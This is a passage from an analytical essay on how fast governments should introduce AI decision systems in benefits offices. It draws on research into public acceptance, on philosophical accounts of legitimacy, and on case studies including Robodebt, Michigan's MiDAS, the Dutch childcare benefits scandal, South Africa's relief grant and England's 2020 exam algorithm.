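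The earlier calculation favoured a system that raised the error rate from 12 percent to 13 because it cut the wait from 40 days to 10. In the third study, claimants would accept about 0.2 percent more wrong rejections for each 1 percent cut in the wait. If that rate holds for a 75 percent cut, they would accept 15 percent more errors, or an error rate of up to 13.8 percent at this office. The faster system would still pass, but by a much smaller margin than the count of lost days suggests. This estimate extends the study's results to a larger cut than it tested, and it applies choices between AI systems to a switch from officials to AI.

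People who disliked a system also tended to expect it to reduce their trust in the government that used it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for others. Respondents gave both answers at the same time, so the correlations do not show that using AI would reduce trust.

Dong and colleagues studied whether people would accept more errors for a faster decision. The AI did not make fewer errors than the officials in any of the combinations they tested. If a system is both faster and more accurate, as in the main version of the invented office, claimants do not have to choose between speed and accuracy. The study's best evidence for caution is that claimants slightly preferred officials even when the AI performed equally well.

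### When people see a machine make a mistake

A system that is more accurate than officials will still make thousands of errors, and people may react more strongly to its errors than to human ones. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Such aversion would favour a slow launch, because an office could find and remove the most obvious errors before many people saw them.

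Waldman and Martin found the opposite. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered ratings of human deciders by 15 points and ratings of programs by 11. Their respondents read an error rate, while Dietvorst's participants watched individual forecasts go wrong and had their own money at stake. A family that is wrongly refused a claim, or sees such a case on the news, is closer to the situation of Dietvorst's participants. But those participants were choosing whose forecasts to rely on, and a family cannot choose who decides its claim.

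Other research is just as divided. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared human decision-makers with machines. In one survey, 54 percent of respondents thought AI would make the fairer decision and 33 percent thought a human would. Students in another study rated an algorithm for university admissions as fairer than human selectors. But in several studies of criminal justice and hiring, people preferred that humans decide, mainly because they believed algorithms ignore context.

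The task explains some of this. One of the reviewed studies found that participants saw algorithms as fairer for simple decisions, where they worried about human bias, and humans as fairer for complex ones, where they worried that a machine would miss special circumstances. People's views of the officials matter too. In an American experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones when they thought few of the officers were Black. This is a reason not to assume that the groups with most to fear from officials will want officials to keep making the decisions.

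People sometimes object to how a decision is made, not to the fact that a machine makes it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers object to algorithms that make moral trade-offs, and also to human employees trained to decide by maximising outcomes. Replacing the software with an official who follows the same formula would not answer that objection.

Courts are likely to meet more resistance than benefit offices. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites representative surveys in Germany and the Netherlands in which people saw legal uses of AI as particularly risky. In the German survey, people also expected little benefit to society from AI that decides legal cases. These surveys do not show that claimants would object as strongly to AI in an office that calculates payments from fixed rules. The gap does not always appear, though, as the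 earlier German experiment on a public body found no systematic difference.

### What the experiments leave out

Respondents in these experiments rate procedures that don't affect them, such as the one that sent John Smith to jail. A family that cannot buy food may judge a refusal of aid differently from someone who reads about it for a few minutes. Fairness ratings also don't show how people would act. Starke and colleagues found only a few studies of what happens when people think an algorithm is unfair, and those mostly asked about intentions, such as whether students would protest.

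Much of the evidence also predates today's AI systems. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, and the first two claimant studies date from 2022, before chatbots became common. Respondents probably imagined a formula that turns a file into a score, not a system that can ask a claimant about a missing pay slip and discuss her answer. The gap could now be smaller, because a conversation gives people a chance to speak, or larger, because people have seen chatbots make things up.

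Researchers have rarely asked people to choose between officials and a system that makes fewer errors, which is the choice governments face. Chen and colleagues described both the human and the machine as highly competent, Waldman and Martin gave human decision-makers and programs the same range of error rates, and Dong and colleagues had the AI perform as well as the human or worse. Each experiment also measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether people's support changes after they have used a system.

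None of these experiments varied the pace of introduction. Dong and colleagues varied how long a claimant waits for a decision, not how long an office waits before using the system. Even a large fairness gap would not show that a gradual launch makes it smaller. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment that describes the same accurate system to everyone, but tells half of the respondents that it will start in every office next month and the other half that it will spend three years in one district first. To make the choice realistic, they would also have to say how many more families would be wrongly refused during those three years.

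## Is being accepted the same as being legitimate?

Surveys of how people rate machine decisions measure perceived legitimacy. They cannot show whether an institution has the right to let software decide, because people sometimes accept an institution that is abusing its power and reject one that is acting properly. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what gives an institution that right, but few of their arguments support introducing a system slowly. Most imply either that an elected body should authorise the system first or that officials should always make certain decisions themselves.

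### When acceptance misleads

The public regarded Volkswagen as an upstanding company until 2015, when American regulators revealed that its diesel cars carried software that cut pollution only during official tests. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use such cases to argue that public approval does not show whether an organisation's power is justified. People could also misplace their trust in a benefits office. If its software counts a one-off payment for unused holiday as monthly income, families who assume the computer must be right will accept refusals they should challenge.

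Even informed acceptance is not enough to make something legitimate, because informed majorities can support injustice. Unlike Volkswagen's customers, the Swiss men who voted two to one in 1959 against letting women vote in national elections knew what they were voting on.

People can also reject a system that works well. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. The tool was highly effective, but in 2018 pressure from residents led the city to return to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate (Huq 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*). Residents had good reason to distrust the city, because officials had told them that contaminated water was safe. But the city had the same authority to replace pipes whichever method it used, and the tool's unpopularity did not make it wrong to use.

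Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public opinion is an especially poor guide to whether automated systems are legitimate, because people rarely re-examine institutions they deal with every day, they tend to think of computers as objective, and companies often keep the details of their systems secret. Public opinion still matters in practice, because an institution needs support to keep operating and campaigners can use a loss of support to force changes.

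### Accuracy and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt take three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who has the right to exercise it, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Accuracy concerns how power is exercised, and it doesn't give anyone the right to exercise it. Even if you would invest your friend's money far better than she does, you have no right to manage it unless she agrees. Likewise, a stranger who slipped into the benefits office and decided every claim correctly would have no right to decide any of them.

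An institution that lacks the right to decide can sometimes still be justified in acting. Apartheid South Africa was an illegitimate state, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that it was still justified in enforcing its law against murder. By the same reasoning, an office might be justified in using unauthorised software to pay hungry families during a crisis, though it would still need authorisation to decide claims that way routinely.

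In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how better judgement can give someone authority. He argued that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. Suppose a taxpayer wants to pay what she owes but often misreads the rules. If software calculates her tax correctly more often than she does, she has good reason to treat its figure as settled.

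Raz also held that an authoritative instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added to it. In the earlier example, an official made fewer errors by always taking a more accurate system's advice than by taking it only sometimes. If her duty is to apply the law correctly, Raz's account suggests that she should defer to the system now.

Raz placed limits on this argument. Authority can cover one matter and not another, so a system might have it over income calculations but not over whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work. On some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a defender of Raz would use this to explain why you cannot take over your friend's savings. In a later essay, Raz added that people need trustworthy grounds for believing that an authority meets the test. An office therefore could not rely on a system's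 accuracy until it had evidence that others could check.

A purely outcome-based view would go further than Raz's. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher objects that such a view would let a court treat witnesses cruelly as long as this produced more accurate verdicts. Danaher therefore judges institutions by both their results and their procedures.

### Why knowing better may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund challenged the step from knowledge to power. Danaher sets out the argument that Estlund wanted to resist:

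1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Giving those people power would make good decisions more likely.
4. Those people should therefore rule.

Estlund called this rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". He thought the fourth step does not follow even if the first three are true, and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that power must be justifiable to the people subject to it on grounds they could reasonably accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He still thought that part of democracy's authority comes from its tendency to make good decisions.

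Estlund's objection that expertise does not make anyone "boss" seems to apply to software as much as to experts, but a caseworker's authority does not come from her skill either. She may decide claims because a legislature created the programme and an agency gave her the job. Software that checks incomes against the limit in the statute can be authorised in the same way. Its accuracy is also easier to establish than political wisdom, because an auditor can compare its decisions with pay slips. Estlund's argument is therefore much stronger against letting software choose the income limit than against letting it apply one.

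In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano gives a different reason for democratic control. People disagree about justice, and everyone's view reflects their own interests and experience. If a few people impose their view, the others have reason to believe that their interests count for less, even if the view is correct. Christiano argues that an equal say lets everyone see that society treats them as equals. An expert who overrides a democratic decision treats other citizens' judgement as inferior.

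Christiano's argument can favour automation. Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that software can carry out a legislature's decisions more faithfully than thousands of officials, who may shirk or pursue their own aims. In the car case, some judges did not apply Kansas's damages cap, although elected representatives had enacted it.

However, software follows the law only if the rules people put into it do. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules adopted without the usual publication and public comment. The system ended health coverage for breast cancer patients under limits that no law authorised, and made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. Coglianese hopes that the need to give algorithms precise goals will push legislatures to write clearer laws, but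 in Colorado the people who built the software wrote their own rules.

### Who sets the trade-off?

In the first example of 1,000 families, the system wrongly refused 70 and wrongly paid 10. Suppose its supplier could adjust it to wrongly refuse 30 and wrongly pay 50. Both settings make 80 errors, so both are 92 percent accurate. Whoever chooses between them is deciding how much worse it is to leave an entitled family without food than to pay one that does not qualify.

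Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automation needs fresh authorisation when it creates this kind of new power. An office that already has the right to decide claims does not need permission for every tool, but it does need fresh authorisation if a supplier starts to make policy or the office's own power changes substantially. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI creates no new need for justification when governments use it within systems that are already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the test should be whether someone new holds power over people or the kind of power has changed, not whether the system is coercive.

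They consider three ways to authorise such power. Consent works poorly for essential services, because a family that needs food aid cannot go to another provider, and the poorest people have the fewest alternatives. The philosopher John Rawls developed a second approach, which justifies power through reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. This may settle questions about basic rights, but reasonable citizens can disagree about whether 70 wrong refusals and 10 wrong awards are worse than 30 wrong refusals and 50 wrong awards.

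Stone and Mittelstadt therefore favour democratic authorisation, in which a legislature or regulator sets the limits and experts make the technical choices within them, much as governments regulate insurers without setting each customer's premium. For the benefits office, a minister could publish how much weight a wrong refusal should carry.

Real democracies do not give everyone an equal say, and food-aid claimants probably have less influence than most. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so imperfect authorisation is better than none. But because the authorisation is imperfect, a vote in parliament does not make claimants' objections irrelevant.

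### Giving up expertise

American legislatures give power to agencies because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to complicated problems. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undermines this justification when it adopts software it does not understand. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and a court ordered the agency to stop using it.

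Coglianese replies that an agency can be expert in how well a tool performs without being able to explain how it works. A food inspector can penalise a company for storing food at the wrong temperature without knowing how a thermometer works, as long as tests show the thermometer is accurate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used an algorithm to identify veterans at risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists.

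The comparison with a thermometer works for decisions that an office can check independently, such as income calculations, but not where the only available test is whether the software agrees with officials. Arkansas fails even Coglianese's test, because its officials missed the errors that the claimants' lawyers found.

Calo and Citron want agencies to keep using technology, but to choose tools that strengthen their expertise and flexibility. An agency that can test its software, find errors in it and change it could meet that condition on the first day. One that outsources all of this work would fail it, however gradually it introduced the system.

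### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is free space. This saves space and time, but no worker could find a book without the software. A series of small changes, each of which looks sensible, could make public decisions equally hard to follow. Introducing systems slowly would not prevent this, and it might make the change harder to notice.

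Danaher also gives the best replies. Algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and the recovered tax pays for public services. Carefully designed algorithms may also be less prone to unconscious bias than officials are. Requiring human review may not help, because reviewers may be unable to understand a complex system, and a public that relies on expert reviewers is ruled by experts instead of algorithms. Danaher concludes pessimistically that society may have to choose between better results and public understanding.

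That trade-off is less severe for a language model that applies a written rule, because a family can check the model's reasons against the rule and the facts. Danaher's worry still applies strongly to a fraud score that combines hundreds of factors.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. Huq examined four possible justifications for such a right and rejected them all.

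- **Accuracy.** Machines often make fewer errors than officials, so a human decision may be less likely to be right.
- **Taking part.** People want to explain themselves, but when a rule depends on a fixed set of facts, other facts cannot change the result. Huq adds that having a powerful stranger judge your failings can be more humiliating than an impersonal machine.
- **Reasons and individual treatment.** People may feel entitled to a reasoned decision about them as individuals, but officials also generalise, and their thinking can be as hard to inspect as an algorithm.
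- **Wider effects on society.** Automation can shift power, but Huq does not think that this supports a general right to have a person decide.

Huq also warns that human review can add errors. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved. If they persuade human reviewers, the grades become less accurate.

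How serious this is depends on who appeals and how often officials decide appeals wrongly. Suppose the benefits office's system wrongly refuses 7,000 families and rightly refuses 40,000. If half of the 7,000 appeal and officials get 12 percent of appeals wrong, they correct 3,080 errors. Total errors would then rise only if more than about 25,700 of the rightly refused families also appealed. But if only 700 wrongly refused families appeal and officials get 30 percent of appeals wrong, they correct 490 errors, and about 1,600 appeals from rightly refused families would introduce as many new ones. An office should therefore help wrongly refused families to appeal and measure how accurately its officials decide appeals.

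Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system that performs badly or discriminates. But an audit of the whole system may come too late for someone it has already failed. Huq mentions Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One official looked into the result and found the error. An office can provide this kind of review without giving everyone a right to have an official decide their case from the start.

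*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, proposes considering how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. Under that approach, an office might refer a refusal to an official when the evidence is weak and the family has no other income.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a more basic objection to automation, arguing that judging people involves moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Relying on data that is easy to count also changes the decision. This objection has force when an official must decide whether a parent had a good reason to leave a job, but little when the only issue is whether the parent's income was below the limit. Huq also excludes morally charged decisions from automation, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to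 a Better Decision* notes that he does not favour replacing officials immediately or indiscriminately.

Keeping an official formally in charge does not resolve these objections. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. Green would require agencies to justify a system, and show that any proposed oversight works, before the public approves its use.

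### The speed of a decision

How fast an institution makes decisions can also matter morally. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) points out that the US Constitution gives defendants a right to a speedy trial, even though a longer trial might uncover more evidence. People expect legislatures, by contrast, to deliberate slowly. They may therefore welcome software that speeds up trials but not software that speeds up lawmaking.

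Susser identifies several problems that speed can cause. A system may judge something before the relevant facts emerge, as when a message that looks threatening turns out to be a joke between friends. Checking people constantly leaves them less time to correct a mistake. Very fast decisions can be hard to understand or contest, and a quick first decision may only move the work to appeals. In the benefits office, a system could refuse a family's application within a second because of a payroll error that the employer would have corrected a week later.

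These problems concern how long the office spends on each claim, not how long it takes to adopt the system. The office could introduce software in every district next month but program it to wait ten days before any refusal, so that families can send missing papers. Or it could take five years to introduce software that refuses people instantly, adding one district at a time. Only the first approach would answer Susser's concern.

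Susser points out that if a system improves over time, the people it judges first face more errors than those it judges later. Suppose officials get 12 percent of claims wrong, and the system gets 11 percent wrong in its first year and 7 percent wrong afterwards. The first district to use it faces more errors than later districts, but fewer than if its officials had kept deciding. If the system got 15 percent wrong in its first year, the office should test it before using it to decide real claims.

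### Which arguments support going slowly?

The table sorts the arguments by what an accurate system might still lack and what an office should do about it.

| Argument | What may be missing | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | Trustworthy evidence that the system decides better | Slow introduction while the office gathers evidence |
| Estlund and Christiano | Democratic control of political choices | Authorisation first; software should not make these choices itself |
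| Stone and Mittelstadt | Authority for new powers | Authorisation first |
| Calo and Citron | Staff who can test and correct the system | Slow introduction while staff learn, or a different tool |
| Danaher | Decisions that people can understand and challenge | Delay if the office can fix this, and otherwise no automation unless the benefits outweigh the loss |
| Huq | Good calibration, or a task suited to machines | Testing and audits; no automation of morally charged decisions |
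| Solove and Matsumi | Moral and emotional judgement | No automation of decisions that need it |
| Susser | Enough time for each case | A slower procedure, whatever the pace of adoption |

Legitimacy is a reason to introduce a system gradually only if the office uses the time to supply what is missing. Six months of running the system on paper can provide evidence of its accuracy, and staff can use those months to learn how to find its errors. This evidence and training make *s*, the first section's term for the share of the damage that a slow launch prevents, greater than zero. If the office does neither, it gains no legitimacy by waiting, and the delay still harms claimants.

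A gradual launch cannot replace a missing law. Suppose a statute requires officials to decide claims, and the office first tries full automation in a district that handles 5,000 of its 100,000 claims a year. Starting small limits the damage, but all 5,000 decisions are still unlawful. Because a legislature can take years to act, as Australia's has, the office should ask for authority early and prepare the system while it waits, so that it can start soon after the law passes.

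Software also cannot gain a democratic mandate to set the level of food aid just through the passage of time. Better technology might eventually answer the objection that software lacks moral judgement, but keeping the current system in one district for five years would not.

People may well come to accept an AI decision system as they get used to it. They could have a good reason, such as having seen it decide fairly, but Stone and Mittelstadt warn that familiarity also makes people less likely to question an institution. Complaints could fall for either reason, so a fall does not prove that the system is legitimate. An office cannot tell which explanation is right unless it also checks whether the decisions are correct and whether people know how to challenge them.

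## What happened when governments automated decisions quickly?

Governments have often automated decisions quickly, and the best-known attempts ended in court rulings, resignations and repayments. These scandals are strong evidence that an office should test a system, confirm that it is lawful and give people a working way to appeal, but most of the systems were inaccurate, unlawful or both, so the scandals are weak evidence against introducing an accurate system quickly. England's 2020 exam-grade algorithm comes closest to testing that, because officials could defend it as accurate on average.

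### Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to find people it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman claims benefits from July to December while earning nothing, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. Her income for the tax year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported nothing. Many claimants have casual or intermittent work, so the method was likely to fail for them. In the Federal Court case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy concluded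 that ministers and senior officials should have seen this.

Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, according to royal commission findings extracted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). After an online system replaced the officers in 2016, the government sent about 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Senate's website (Navigate Senate Committees). At that rate, if one recipient in 50 had disputed a notice, the disputes would have roughly matched the officers' former workload.

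Claimants had to prove that they did not owe the money. If they failed to explain the difference in income, the government recorded a debt and could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging, but the government kept using the method for everyone else.

The government could have known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The department then advised that the law would have to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved it with what the royal commission called "remarkable speed", expecting the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

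Claimants began a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people's deaths were connected to the debts. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million, in addition to A$112 million from an earlier settlement. The last claimants should receive their money by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

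Officials ran pilots of Robodebt in 2015 before the online system started in September 2016. A pilot could not make the method lawful, and it would reveal false debts only if someone checked them against people's actual pay. The recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) include telling ministers whether a proposal needs new legislation, consulting frontline staff and claimants' groups, publishing the rules that the software follows and giving people a clear way to seek review. A slower pace is not among the 57 recommendations.

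### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, compared claimants' reports with employers' records and could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period that included weeks without work. If the figures conflicted, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. A claimant who did not reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any official looking at the case.

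Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency posted it to an online account they had stopped using. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. The agency could also seize wages and tax refunds, so some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015, after about two years and a federal lawsuit. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were wrong. A random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 false findings, so very little checking would have revealed the problem. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

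### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for investigation. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. As a result, people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls racial profiling.

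This was decision support, since officials still handled the cases the model selected. But they could not see why a claim had a high score, and the authorities stopped parents' payments during investigations. A missing signature could lead to a demand for immediate payment of large sums. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of finding fraud, which gave them a reason to pursue weak accusations.

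Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, and some lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no answer. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, because harsh repayment rules would have ruined families no matter how the authorities selected them. Haste is not a good explanation, since the model had been in use for about five years before the scandal became public. Outsiders could not use that time to find the fault because of the secrecy around the model.

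### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic lockdown. More than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, 2025), Judge Twala accepted that the government had acted swiftly. The case mostly concerned rules the government added later.

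From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their names against government databases and checked with their banks how much money they had received that month. If the two sources conflicted, the bank's figure took precedence. The income limit was later set at R624 a month, so a woman who received R700 to keep for her sister could lose the grant. The databases also still listed people as having jobs or student funding that had ended.

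Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal, so the woman could not have explained the R700. According to Roberts (2026), lawyers for the groups challenging the rules told the appeal court that the databases were wrong 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals failed. Researchers estimated in 2021, before the 2022 rules, that the system wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million.

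Approvals for a South African social grant fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. But the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April, so the figures cannot show how many people the software wrongly excluded.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as an error. The government argued that any money a person received, including gifts, could count as income or financial support. By that standard, the bank check was often accurate. Judge Twala held that income means regular money from work or investments, and that financial support means regular help to which the person has a right. Under those definitions, the check refused people who qualified. The National Treasury said his reading could raise the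 cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year. The judge concluded that the government had used the rules to limit the number of recipients.

The judge ruled against the online-only applications, the two automated checks and the ban on new evidence. The government appealed. On 25 August 2026 it told the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant as ordered could cost R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people now receive the grant, worth R370 a month, and the government has put off the policy meant to replace it until the court rules.

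### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Universities still needed A-level grades by August to decide who got a place. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students in that subject from strongest to weakest. It expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so it built a statistical model to correct them.

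For larger classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. It set the share of students who would receive each grade as

*c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade in the subject, and *r* is the share of this year's students whose earlier exam results the regulator could find. The regulator used earlier results to predict what share of this year's class would get the grade (*q*) and what share of the previous classes would have got it (*p*).

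Suppose 10 percent of a school's recent history students got the top grade, *q* is 14 percent, *p* is 12 percent, and the regulator has everyone's earlier results. The school then gets top grades for 10 + (14 − 12) = 12 percent of this year's history students, or three in a class of 25. These go to the three students ranked highest, and the fourth cannot get one, however good her work. If nobody at the school had got a top grade in recent years and this year's class looked no stronger than earlier ones, nobody would get one this year.

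The formula was unreliable for small classes, so the regulator kept teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and blended them with the formula's results for classes of up to about 15. Fee-paying schools tend to have smaller classes, so they benefited more from generous grading by teachers. Their share of A and A* grades, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools (state schools that do not select by ability).

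#### How accurate was the model?

The national results looked reasonable. About 28 percent of grades were A or A*, compared with about 25 percent in 2019. The teachers' grades would have raised the figure to about 38 percent. If standards and students were similar to the year before, at least 13 of every 100 teacher grades were too high.

A model can get the national total right and still give the grades to the wrong students. A school may get the three top grades it deserves, but one may go to the student ranked third when the student ranked fourth was better. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it predicted the exact grade for roughly half to two-thirds of students in most large subjects. Even these figures overstated how well the model would work in 2020, because the test ranked students by their real exam marks, while in 2020 the model had to rely on teachers' rankings, which nobody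 could check.

Exam grades contain errors too. Ofqual's earlier research found that the chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would give ranged from about 96 percent in mathematics to 52 percent in English language and literature. That September, its acting head told MPs that exam grades are reliable to one grade either way. The model was therefore probably less accurate than exams in most subjects, though by less than its critics assumed.

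Nobody measured how often the teachers' grades were exactly right. The closest evidence comes from the grades that teachers predict for university applications. The economists Murphy and Wyness found that only 16 percent of applicants achieved exactly the points predicted for their best three subjects, and most of the others did worse. Teachers have a reason to be optimistic in those predictions, so their 2020 grades were probably more accurate than this figure suggests. Even so, the model may well have been more accurate than the grades that replaced it.

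#### Four days

On 13 August, students learned that the model had lowered about 39 percent of the teachers' grades, or around 280,000. Some lost university places that day. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government gave every student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

Students had little chance of challenging a result. Schools could appeal over mistakes in the data, but the model could not take account of evidence about an individual student's work. Two days before the results, the government promised that students could use their marks in practice exams to appeal. Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

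Before choosing the model, Ofqual consulted the public and received more than 12,000 responses, most of which supported its general approach. But nobody yet knew whom the method would hurt, and the consultation did little to protect Ofqual once students had their results. In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society offered independent experts, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive. Ofqual published the full method only on results day. It also ignored the warning from Scotland, which had used a similar approach, published its results on 4 August and abandoned them a week later.

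The reversal is weak evidence that people prefer teachers' judgement to a statistical model. No grades fell and about two-fifths rose, so students, like the participants in the Swedish experiments, had good reason to welcome the change whatever they thought of the procedure.

Few people protest in ordinary years, when examiners also use students' earlier results to keep the national share of each grade fairly stable, so statistics alone did not cause the anger over the 2020 grades. The difference is that in ordinary years each student sits an exam, and better answers earn a better mark. In 2020, students who had worked hard for two years found that their school's past results limited their grades. Objecting to this is reasonable even if the model makes fewer errors overall, because the objection is about which facts should count towards a grade.

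The teachers' grades moved the harm to students who were harder to identify. More students qualified for popular courses than universities had planned for, and some had to wait a year. Students who got accurate grades from strict teachers competed with others whose teachers had been generous. Those students could not easily tell that they had lost anything, much like the families an office would wrongly refuse during a delay.

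### Would a slower launch have helped?

People were better off without Robodebt and MiDAS, so delaying either system would have helped them. These scandals therefore cannot show how much delay is worth accepting when a system would help people.

The table lists a check that could have exposed each fault before launch.

| System | Main fault | A check that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | False debts with no legal basis | Legal advice, and pay slips from a sample of cases |
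| MiDAS | 93 percent of reviewed fraud findings were wrong | Officials' review of a few dozen findings |
| Dutch risk model | Nationality raised the risk score | An outside review of the model's inputs |
| South African grant | Bank deposits counted as income | Asking some rejected applicants what the deposits were for |
| English exam model | Wrong grades for individuals, with no way to contest them | Showing schools their results before publication |

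Most of these checks would have taken only weeks. Time alone did not help much, as Robodebt lasted more than four years and the Dutch model ran for about five before the scandal broke. In both countries people complained while the system was in use, but officials did not act on what they learned. A system that sends 20,000 notices a week reaches about 87,000 people in a month, so how quickly an office can notice a fault and stop matters at least as much as how quickly it launches.

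England is different because the government had no ordinary exam to use instead, and a delay would have left students without grades when universities were deciding whom to admit. The regulator could still have published the method in the spring and given schools a week or two to identify implausible results. The government might have had to abandon the model anyway, since hundreds of thousands of students would still have received lower grades than their teachers had proposed. But the checks would have corrected some of the worst cases before anyone lost a university place.

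### What the scandals did to trust

Courts and inquiries counted debts and refunds, but they did not measure how trust changed. Their evidence comes mainly from people who were harmed. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) quotes one person who told an Australian Senate committee, "I really lost my trust in the government". This is credible evidence of that person's experience, but it cannot show whether the other 433,000 people reacted similarly, or whether trust changed among Australians who never received a notice.

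National opinion is a poor measure of how these scandals affected trust. The Dutch cabinet fell in January 2021, two months before an election, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first and he stayed in office. Scott Morrison, who had approved Robodebt's development as a minister, won Australia's 2019 election as prime minister while the scheme was still running. Voters had many other concerns, and the pandemic also affected trust in the Netherlands. These results make it hard to argue that an automation scandal reliably destroys public support for a government, but they do not show that trust was undamaged.

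The clearest effect was on later policy. When England cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary said he would put his trust "in teachers rather than algorithms". The government did not apply a model to the teachers' grades, and the share of A and A* grades across the UK rose to about 45 percent, returning to about its 2019 level only in 2023. A bad launch can lead a government to give up a whole method, including versions that might have worked better. This risk is one of the strongest reasons for a careful launch, though the case also shows that withdrawing a system has drawbacks.

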